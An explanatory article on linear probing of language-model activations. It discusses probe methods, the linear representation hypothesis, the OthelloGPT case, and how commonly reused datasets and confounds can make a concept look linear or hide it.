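# How the choice of probing datasets shapes what interpretability research claims to know

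## What does it mean to say that a concept is linear in a language model?

Probing is a method for studying what a language model computes internally. A researcher feeds the model a probing dataset, which is a set of labelled texts such as true and false statements, records the numbers the model produces while processing them, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. When a linear classifier does this well, researchers commonly conclude that the model represents the concept as a direction in the space of those numbers, as they have for truth, sentiment, political leaning and many other concepts. A few probing datasets recur throughout the literature. A good score on one of them may reflect a fact about the model or a fact about the texts, and telling these apart requires care about what "linear" means.

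### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers learned in training) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sports and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

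Layers add to the vector and do not replace it. If hₗ is a token's vector on entering layer l, then

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that layers use to pass information to one another. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, "activation" means the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token.

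John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that concepts need not add up just because the layers' outputs do. Every block is a non-linear function of its input, so adding a vector at one layer changes the outputs of all later layers in ways that no simple formula predicts. The architecture does not determine whether a given concept has a direction, so that has to be tested by experiment.

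### How researchers train and score a linear probe

A common linear probe is logistic regression. It turns an activation h into a probability that the text has the label:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight per dimension. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds the products, b shifts the total, and σ maps the result to a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) over the labelled examples, where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. The language model stays fixed during training, and the learned w is the probe's direction.

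Difference of means needs no such optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples (μ⁺) and of the negative ones (μ⁻) and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe and score a new activation h as σ(θ·h). For test examples from the same distribution as the training data, they use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the decision boundary to account for other features that vary in the data.

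Difference of means and logistic regression can yield different directions from the same data. Suppose that truth moves an activation by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and that a statement's topic, which is unrelated to its truth, moves it by varying amounts along (0.5, 1). Difference of means gives (1, 0) up to scale, because the topics average out. If the topics vary enough, logistic regression will tend towards (1, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the topic direction. This direction classifies the dataset better, but truth varies along (1, 0), and adding (1, −0.5) to an activation would change the topic as well. Marks and Tegmark make the same point in general form, and it is one reason a high score does not by itself identify "the" direction of a concept.

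Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. It should be compared with a baseline, because a probe that labels every statement true scores 90% when nine statements in ten are true. AUROC, which does not depend on a fixed threshold, is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value well below 0.5 means that the direction points the wrong way. The two measures can differ sharply when a researcher applies a probe to new text. If every score shifts upwards by the same large amount, the probe will classify every example as positive and its accuracy on a balanced dataset will fall to 50%, but its AUROC will not change.

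Either score means little on the training examples. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points in general position, however they are labeled. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 354 statements, and the models they study have thousands of dimensions, so a probe could perfectly fit random labels for those statements. Researchers therefore report scores on held-out examples, but these usually come from the same dataset and share its templates and topics.

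### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it this wording, which made it popular, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature here is roughly any property of the input that a model might track. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. The argument is that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, for which this format is natural. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

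That sum describes how features combine into an activation. A probe goes in the opposite direction, from the activation back to a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the assumption that models represent features linearly from the assumption that a linear function can then recover them. Probing accuracy directly tests only the second assumption.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) draws a useful distinction between the weak hypothesis that some of the features a network uses are linear directions and the strong hypothesis that all of them are. Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one speculative, and warned that finding more linear features does little to establish it.

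One clear counterexample would refute the strong form, and researchers have proposed several, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. Whether these succeed depends on the definition of linearity. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's wording had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle of weekdays contradicts the first claim but may still be compatible with the second.

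The weak form is much harder to refute because it claims only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues describe the standard reply to a non-linear finding, which is that the concept was never one of the "some". A linear result for one concept also doesn't establish that the next is linear, and it may not carry over to the new models, with different activation spaces, that keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. Smith later conceded that his evidence showed only that more than zero things are directions. Almost nobody disputes that, but it does little to predict whether a particular probe for truth will work on a particular kind of text.

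### Fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the texts

Lee and colleagues propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. On their formulation, a feature is linearly represented at a given place in a given model, over a given distribution of inputs, if there are a W and a b such that

E[ ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D

The table explains the symbols, and h(x) is shorthand for the survey's notation. The examples follow a set-up from Marks and Tegmark, except that the tolerance is arbitrary.

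| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M | the model | LLaMA-2-13B |
| l | the location: a layer and a token position | layer 15, at the closing full stop |
| D | the evaluation distribution | statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" |
| x | one text from D | "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." |
| h(x) | the activation of M at l for the text x | a list of 5,120 numbers |
| y(x) | the correct value of the feature | true or false |
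| W, b | weights and offsets that give each possible answer a score | the trained probe |
| ℓ | the loss, a penalty for a wrong output | 0 if right, 1 if wrong |
| E | the average over D | the share of statements the probe gets wrong |
| ε | the tolerance | 0.05 |

With this loss, the left-hand side equals one minus the accuracy, so the condition requires a linear probe to be at least 95% accurate. Other losses cover features with numerical values.

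Changing any of the fixed items can change whether a concept counts as linear. Studies of several concepts have found that linear probes work best in middle layers, but the main theoretical arguments for linearity concern only the last layer. Features with the same name can also differ: one study of "gender" uses pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another uses sentences about nurses that invite a stereotype. For D, Lee and colleagues cite a result that predates modern language models. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on tests of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", which researchers solved by adding and subtracting vectors. The same vectors scored below 30% on a larger collection of analogies called BATS.

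The formulation makes a claim testable, but not necessarily interesting. Whether a probe passes depends on the choice of ε, since one with 93% accuracy passes at 0.1 and fails at 0.05. More importantly, the inequality depends on the feature only through its labels on D. If every true statement in D is also the longer one of its pair, then "true" and "longer" have identical labels on D. Any W and b that satisfy the condition for one then satisfy it for the other, and only texts outside D can distinguish the two features.

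### Reading a concept and using it

Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that the literature often merges. The first, which they call representation formation, is that a linear function can read the concept from the activations, and the inequality concerns this claim. The second, representation use, is that the model relies on that representation to produce its output. A probe could find information that later parts of the model don't use. To support a claim of use, a researcher must intervene by replacing the activation with an altered one and checking that the output changes as expected for that concept.

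Steering is the simplest such intervention. It replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes effects that hold on average but vary from input to input and are unreliable for many behaviours. Concept erasure removes from the activations the information that lets a linear probe predict a concept. The researcher then looks at what the model can no longer do.

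Sparse autoencoders are instead used to find directions without labeled data. They are networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and researchers then have to work out what each direction represents. Anthropic reported one that found 13 million features.

### The example of OthelloGPT

Whether a concept appears linear can depend on how researchers define the feature they probe for, as in the case of OthelloGPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves using only lists of earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained probes to recover the state of each square from the model's activations. Non-linear probes succeeded and linear ones did poorly, which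 suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the model and changed the labels. In place of "black", "white" and "empty", they used "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Probe | First layer probed | Layer 4, counting from 0 | Best layer |
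|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0 | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The 62% figure is barely above the 61.8% that comes from always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game. A plausible explanation for the 75% ceiling is that a linear probe can detect empty squares but not the colour of a disc. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when the product m·t is +1, and no weighted sum of m and t reproduces that product. Empty squares make up about half the board over a whole game, so a probe that identifies all of them and guesses the colour of every disc scores about 75%.

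The model, the layers and the games were the same, and only y(x) in the inequality changed. With a tolerance of 0.05, that changed the answer from "not linear" to "linear".

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc in the model's internal board, and compared the moves it predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The earlier method of editing activations through a non-linear probe left 0.12. So the model uses these directions. From about the middle of the game, however, it often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which hints that it also has a second, simpler way to find them.

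Other networks also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout without labels, with up to 99% accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues took their own success as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white seem like the obvious categories to a person looking at the board, but a researcher who probed only for those would have reported a non-linear representation. They also imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly and squared distance linearly. Since Newton's law uses the square, it is hard to say which is the natural feature to probe for.

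## Which datasets keep recurring, and what is in them?

For a game such as Othello, a program can generate unlimited legal games and work out the state of every square from the rules. For truth or sentiment, somebody has to write or collect the texts and decide on their labels, and these choices fix both D and y(x) in the inequality of Lee and colleagues. Researchers often reuse a dataset that somebody else made for another purpose.

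### True and false statements from templates

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, wanted to detect when a language model had just written something false. They needed statements that were clearly true or false and concerned facts in the model's training data. The statements also had to fall into separate topics, so that they could train a classifier on some topics and test it on another. They found no such dataset, so they built one with 6,084 sentences: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 scientific facts.

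For every topic except the scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell started from a reference table, such as a list of the elements and their properties. They turned a row into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false version by substituting a value from another row picked at random, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". This procedure produces some odd English ("The llama has a diet of herbivore") and some obvious falsehoods, such as a whale with "a long, tubular snout, large ears, and a powerful digging ability". They had ChatGPT write the scientific facts and the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that at least one checker had questioned.

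Marks and Tegmark had a different question, which was whether a model has a single representation of truth across topics and sentence forms. They therefore wrote several small datasets, each with one template and one topic:

| Set | Example | Label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true | 1,496 |
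| Spanish–English | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false | 354 |
| Negated Spanish–English | The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'neighbor'. | true | 354 |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true | 1,980 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | It is the case both that … and that … | either | 1,500 |
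| Two city statements joined by "or" | It is the case either that … or that … | either | 1,500 |
| Likely | a passage that ends in a probable or an improbable token | probable or improbable | 10,000 |

The cities all have more than 500,000 inhabitants, and the list leaves out city-states and names that two cities share. Each city appears in one true and one false sentence, and each country appears in false sentences about as often as in true ones. Otherwise a probe could score well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with several good translations. The number sets use fifty-one to ninety-nine without the multiples of ten, which leaves 45 numbers. Each set contains all 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. In the "and" sentences, each half is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently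 of the other, so half of the combined sentences are true.

The "likely" set contains passages of up to 100 tokens generated by LLaMA-13B, rather than factual statements. One passage is the opening of a market report on sweaters. The last token of each passage is either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. Marks and Tegmark used the set to check that a truth probe was not merely detecting probable text.

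"The Geometry of Truth" also tests its probes on less carefully curated datasets from earlier work: Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies, 31,960 factual recall statements, and 4,450 claims written by GPT-3 and judged by human raters. Some of the raters' labels are arguable. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labelled true, although tomatoes are usually treated as a vegetable in cooking.

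### Questions with popular wrong answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains questions that invite false answers people believe, unlike the claim that Baghdad is in China, which few people believe. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the tempting answer is seven years of bad luck. A model that learns to imitate human text may learn such answers, and Lin and colleagues built the benchmark to measure how often this happens.

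TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, with a median length of nine words. Each question comes with true and false reference answers and a source. Lin and colleagues tested a first batch on GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An outside validator chose between one true and one false answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the reference answers on seven.

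Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for testing models that had seen none of its items, so a researcher who trains a probe on its answers is using it in a way they did not intend. Marks and Tegmark avoided it because its questions are intentionally misleading. They also concede that they cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" with their own simple statements, whereas TruthfulQA consists largely of questions on which a common belief is false. Both datasets use the labels "true" and "false", but a probe could do well on one by tracking a property that does not predict the labels in the other.

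### Film reviews

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains about 12,000 sentences from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Richard Socher and colleagues published it in 2013 to study how the sentiment of a sentence arises from its parts, so human raters scored phrases as well as whole sentences. Scores run from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, with 0.5 as neutral, according to *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021). One positive sentence calls a film the definition of a "small" movie but "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher".

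SST-2 reduces the scores to two classes. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes a way to do this from a five-point scale by removing the neutral sentences, then labeling those below the midpoint negative and those above it positive.

Two papers that use the two-class data may be using different texts. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) lists 6,920 training, 872 development and 1,821 test examples. Pham and colleagues use about 70,000 examples, most of which must be phrases, since there are only about 12,000 sentences. Their classifier, trained on this larger version, was 92.66% accurate on its development set and 87.83% on a development set of whole sentences.

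IMDB consists of complete reviews from the film website of that name. Andrew Maas and colleagues released it in 2011 for sentiment analysis research, and its positive and negative labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. *The Explanation Game* (2020) reports 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, with an average length of 280 tokens, compared with 19 for SST. A review of that length can retell the plot, praise the acting and still judge the film negatively, but it gets only one label.

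### Sentence pairs about photographs

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, whose 570,152 pairs were meant to be enough to train neural networks on the task. The largest comparable training set at the time had 4,500 examples.

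The premises in SNLI are photo captions from the existing Flickr30k dataset. About 2,500 crowd workers read the captions without seeing the photographs and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label each pair in about a tenth of the dataset. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

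The meaning of SNLI's labels depends on the photographs. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts a report of a sinking in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat, and earlier datasets had left such questions open. In SNLI, both sentences describe one scene, so a contradiction is a pair of captions that cannot fit the same photograph. This convention is sensible, but it differs from the meaning of "contradiction" in logic. The writing task also affected the labels. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, review evidence that models trained on incomplete inputs do well at inference tasks of this kind.

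Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues added explanations to SNLI in 2018 to make e-SNLI. Crowd workers wrote a short reason for each label and marked the words that decided it. In an example from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the marked words are "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Researchers use these marks to check whether an explanation method picks out the same words as people. The dataset has about 569,000 pairs, roughly SNLI without the pairs that have no majority label.

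### What the datasets have in common

| Dataset | Source of the text | Source of the labels | Typical length | Classes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | templates, ChatGPT | reference tables, ChatGPT, two checkers | one sentence | 2 | six topics |
| Marks and Tegmark's templates | templates | reference lists, arithmetic | one sentence | 2 | one per set |
| TruthfulQA | its authors | its authors | nine-word question and an answer | 2 | 38 categories |
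| SST-2 | film reviewers | human raters | 19 tokens | 2 | films |
| IMDB | film reviewers | the reviewers' star ratings | 280 tokens | 2 | films |
| SNLI and e-SNLI | photo captions, crowd workers | crowd workers | 14 and 8 tokens | 3 | photographed scenes |

All of these datasets are in English. Most items are one or two sentences long, and most of the datasets cover a single domain or a handful of topics. IMDB has longer items, and TruthfulQA covers a wider range of topics. Broader collections exist, such as MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws its premises from nine spoken and written sources, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024).

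The classes are also unusually clean because researchers removed doubtful cases at nearly every stage. Azaria and Mitchell dropped disputed facts. Marks and Tegmark dropped ambiguous translations and kept only the GPT-3 claims on which no rater disagreed. SST-2 leaves out neutral sentences, and Bowman and colleagues excluded pairs without a majority label from their experiments. Each decision is reasonable, but as a result, a high score on these sets provides no information about half-true claims, lukewarm reviews or inferences that competent readers disagree about, all of which are common in ordinary text.

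### How concentrated is the field?

No one seems to have published a systematic survey of which datasets probing or interpretability papers use. The available evidence covers concepts, individual papers or neighbouring fields.

In their survey, Lee and colleagues tabulate studies that looked for linear representations of concepts. Twelve entries report finding one. Gender and the relation between a country and its capital each appear in three of these, and sentiment and truthfulness each appear in two. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is incomplete unless it names a dataset, but their table has columns only for the model, layer and feature.

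A second table in the survey sorts papers by how they use the hypothesis. It lists 38 that rely on it to justify a linear method such as probing, steering or sparse autoencoders, 11 that report supporting examples and 6 that report counterexamples. Two of the 38 are also among the 11, but most of the 38 are not listed as testing the hypothesis. The count for the phrase itself rose from 16 papers by the end of 2023 to 612 by December 2025, but this measures only the spread of a term. The total includes a 1976 paper on how people picture numbers, and it does not count the papers that assume linearity or the datasets they use.

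Which datasets recur also depends on what researchers are probing for. Before truth and sentiment became popular subjects, much probing concerned grammar. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists some datasets commonly used in that work, including BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each grammatical phenomenon. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, wrote that the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied". He also pointed out that the method itself encourages reuse, because probes need labels, which limits researchers to properties that somebody has already annotated, often only in English.

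Some papers take their datasets from earlier ones. In 2019 Jain and Wallace studied whether a model's attention weights explain its predictions. *Order in the Court* (2021) used their splits and preprocessing for SST-2 and IMDB and added SNLI, and *The Explanation Game* chose datasets to match Jain and Wallace's. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) adopted the tasks of an earlier paper, including all three of these datasets. These papers study which words influence a prediction rather than directions in activation space, but truth-probing research also reuses datasets. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's study with their statements, and a LessWrong forum post, *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs*, used their scientific facts to study lying in 15 models. Such examples are easy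 to find, and they do not show how many papers did not reuse earlier datasets.

For machine learning as a whole there are real counts. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed tens of thousands of dataset uses recorded on the website Papers With Code. For each task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from statistics on income. If xᵢ is the number of times that papers on the task use dataset i, and there are n datasets, then

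G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ)

The Gini coefficient used here is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. It includes a small-sample correction, which multiplies it by n/(n − 1) for a task with n datasets. By 2020 the median task had a value of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if papers used one of them 17 times and the other four twice each. The estimated rise between 2015 and 2020, from a statistical model, was 0.113, with a weaker trend in language processing. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses.

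Language processing also relied less on datasets made for other tasks. Such datasets accounted for 27.4% of dataset uses in the median language processing task, compared with 71.9% in the median computer vision task. The study did not treat interpretability separately. Judging by the datasets described here, interpretability may be closer to computer vision in this respect, since SST-2, IMDB, SNLI and TruthfulQA were all made for purposes other than probing.

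*DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers with a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which surveys 200 papers on visualisation, identified 144 datasets, of which 106 appeared only once. These findings are compatible, since a field can have a few popular datasets and many that are rarely used. It would be unsurprising if interpretability research showed the same pattern, but nobody appears to have checked.

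### Reasons for using the same texts again

The most familiar reason to reuse a dataset is to compare results. Nanda and colleagues could trace their OthelloGPT result to the choice of labels only because everything else had stayed the same. Koch and colleagues, who are generally critical of concentration on a few datasets, accept that a field has to work with a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good. But the comparison depends on the texts being the same. *The Explanation Game* warns that its training and test sets may differ from those of the papers it follows, and the two versions of SST-2 show how much such a difference can matter.

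Researchers also reuse datasets because new ones are expensive to build. SNLI, for example, took 2,500 workers. Datasets for truth probes must cover facts the model has learned. If a probe fails on obscure medical claims, the model may have no direction for truth, or it may never have learned the facts. Statements about large cities mostly rule out the second explanation, which is why Marks and Tegmark kept theirs simple.

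Simple statements also allow tests that natural text does not, such as whether a truth probe only detects probable text. In the cities set, the truth of a sentence and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it have a correlation of 0.85, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. In the negated set the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that tracked probability would do well on the first set and worse than chance on the second. For the Spanish words, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89. Film reviews have no matched versions like these, so somebody would have to rewrite each one by hand.

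One dataset is enough if the claim is only that a linear representation exists. Lee and colleagues' condition concerns a single dataset, D, and a causal test can use the same texts. A researcher needs only film reviews to show that a model represents their sentiment linearly. Repeating the experiment on other models strengthens that claim but doesn't extend it to other texts, so ten papers that probe ten models with SST-2 still cover only one set of texts.

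## How can a dataset make a concept look linear, or hide it?

A linear probe can score well on a dataset even when the model has no general direction for the concept. This can happen if the texts cover a narrow range, if a confound (a property other than the concept) correlates with the label, if the activations are rich enough to fit almost any label, or if nearly any direction works on the data. A probe can also score badly when the model does have a general direction, if the texts rarely express the concept or the sample is too small.

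### Narrow slices of language

For example, OthelloGPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours". If the researchers had collected only positions with black to move, "mine" and "black" would have been the same label, and a linear probe for black would have reached about 99% accuracy. On positions with white to move, the same probe would have got the colour of nearly every disc wrong. Disc colour is therefore linear over positions where the same player is to move, but non-linear over all positions.

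In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem with natural text. They gave whole sentences to BERT, a language model from 2018, and recorded the 768 numbers in its final layer at a special token that BERT adds to each sentence. They called each of these numbers a neuron. To find out what a neuron meant, they ranked all the sentences in a corpus by its value and read the top ten.

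Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described past events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each corpus on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

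To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a random sample of Wikipedia as a fourth corpus. They then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Since random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, a clear pattern in one corpus is little evidence that the model uses that direction.

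The explanation is mostly geometric. A linear classifier could accurately identify a sentence's corpus from its activation alone, so the corpora occupy different regions of activation space. Within a region, sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content. The sentences in each corpus that lie furthest along a given direction are at the edge of that corpus's region. They tend to share a theme because they are close together, but the theme can differ between corpora.

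Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global, dataset-level and local concepts. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction from any starting point leads to more sentences about mathematics. If it is a dataset-level concept, this happens only in the region one dataset occupies. If it is a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

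They also measured how often such trends hold across corpora. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's value, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For 915 common words, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend in each corpus, but only 1.9% did so in all four. About 0.5% would do so if the corpora were unrelated, so some directions seem to be global. But among the pairs with a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, about a fifth rose in one corpus and fell in the other.

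A labelled dataset gives stronger evidence that a direction represents a concept than the ten sentences that activate the direction most. But the labels constrain the direction only in the region the dataset occupies, which is probably small for film reviews or statements about cities.

### Confounds

Some probing studies take each class from a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in research on types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation for an observation). A linear probe on layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

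The probe may only have been detecting which benchmark each question came from. LogiQA questions have a passage and four possible answers, ARC-Challenge has science questions with four answers, and αNLI questions have two. Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%.

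A toy example shows how a confound can take over a probe. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let c be +1 for one text format and −1 for another, and let the activation be (t, 3c). The model represents truth perfectly along the first axis, but format moves the activation three times as far. In the training data, half the statements are true, half have each format, and t and c have a correlation of 0.8, which means that they agree for 90% of statements. True statements have an average activation of (1, 3 × 0.8) = (1, 2.4) and false ones of (−1, −2.4), so difference of means gives

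θ = (1, 2.4) − (−1, −2.4) = (2, 4.8)

A statement's score is θ·h = 2t + 14.4c. The second term is always the larger one, so the sign of the score follows c, and the probe is right only when format and truth agree:

| Correlation of truth and format in the test data | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 90% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 |
| −0.8 | 10% | 0.19 |

With no correlation, AUROC stays above 0.5 because true statements still score higher than false ones in the same format.

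Logistic regression would avoid this problem. The training data contains all four combinations of truth and format, and the first axis separates true from false perfectly. On such data, logistic regression with no penalty on large weights tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, the distance to the closest example. Its direction is (1, 0), because any weight on format would bring the boundary closer to the statements whose format and truth disagree. A strong penalty would push the result back towards difference of means. Marks and Tegmark's covariance correction would also work if a little noise were added to make the matrix invertible, because format varies within each class and truth does not.

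However, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a largest-margin probe can use a confound even when the concept alone gives perfect accuracy. This happens if the confound separates the examples closest to the boundary that the concept alone would give. Suppose the 10% of statements with the "wrong" format are especially clear cases, with t equal to ±4. The largest-margin direction is then (2, 1). A probe with this direction classifies every training example correctly, but it gives a true statement with t = 1 in the wrong format a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1 and so classifies it as false.

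Kumar and colleagues mainly studied concept erasure. If the probe's direction mixes truth and format, erasing it damages both. In their experiments on inference, sentiment and tweets, erasure removed more of the information needed for the main task when that task was more strongly correlated with the erased concept.

At a correlation of 1, logistic regression cannot separate the concept from the format. The training data contain only (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the largest-margin direction is (1, 3). This gives the score t + 9c, and its sign is set by the format.

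Sahoo and colleagues' data have this problem because each type of reasoning comes from one benchmark. The problem affects their correction as much as the original probe. In the toy example with a correlation of 1, subtracting what format predicts turns both activations into (0, 0), which removes truth along with format. Subtracting what the benchmark predicts likewise removes the differences between the class averages, so a linear probe has nothing left to use. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B represented deduction perfectly.

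Sahoo and colleagues concede that their correction may remove real signal, and they leave to future work a milder one that subtracts only option count and length. Steering the model from one type of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size, but they tested this on at most 15 questions. Their experiments show that the 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning types, but the design is too limited to support their conclusion that the separation is "entirely driven by format confounds".

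A confound can also occur within a single dataset. *Probing the Probes* (2025) defines a spurious feature as one that predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, and finds that linear probes are often highly accurate yet rely heavily on such features. The study used equal numbers of positive and negative examples for its probes, so balancing the labels does not solve the problem.

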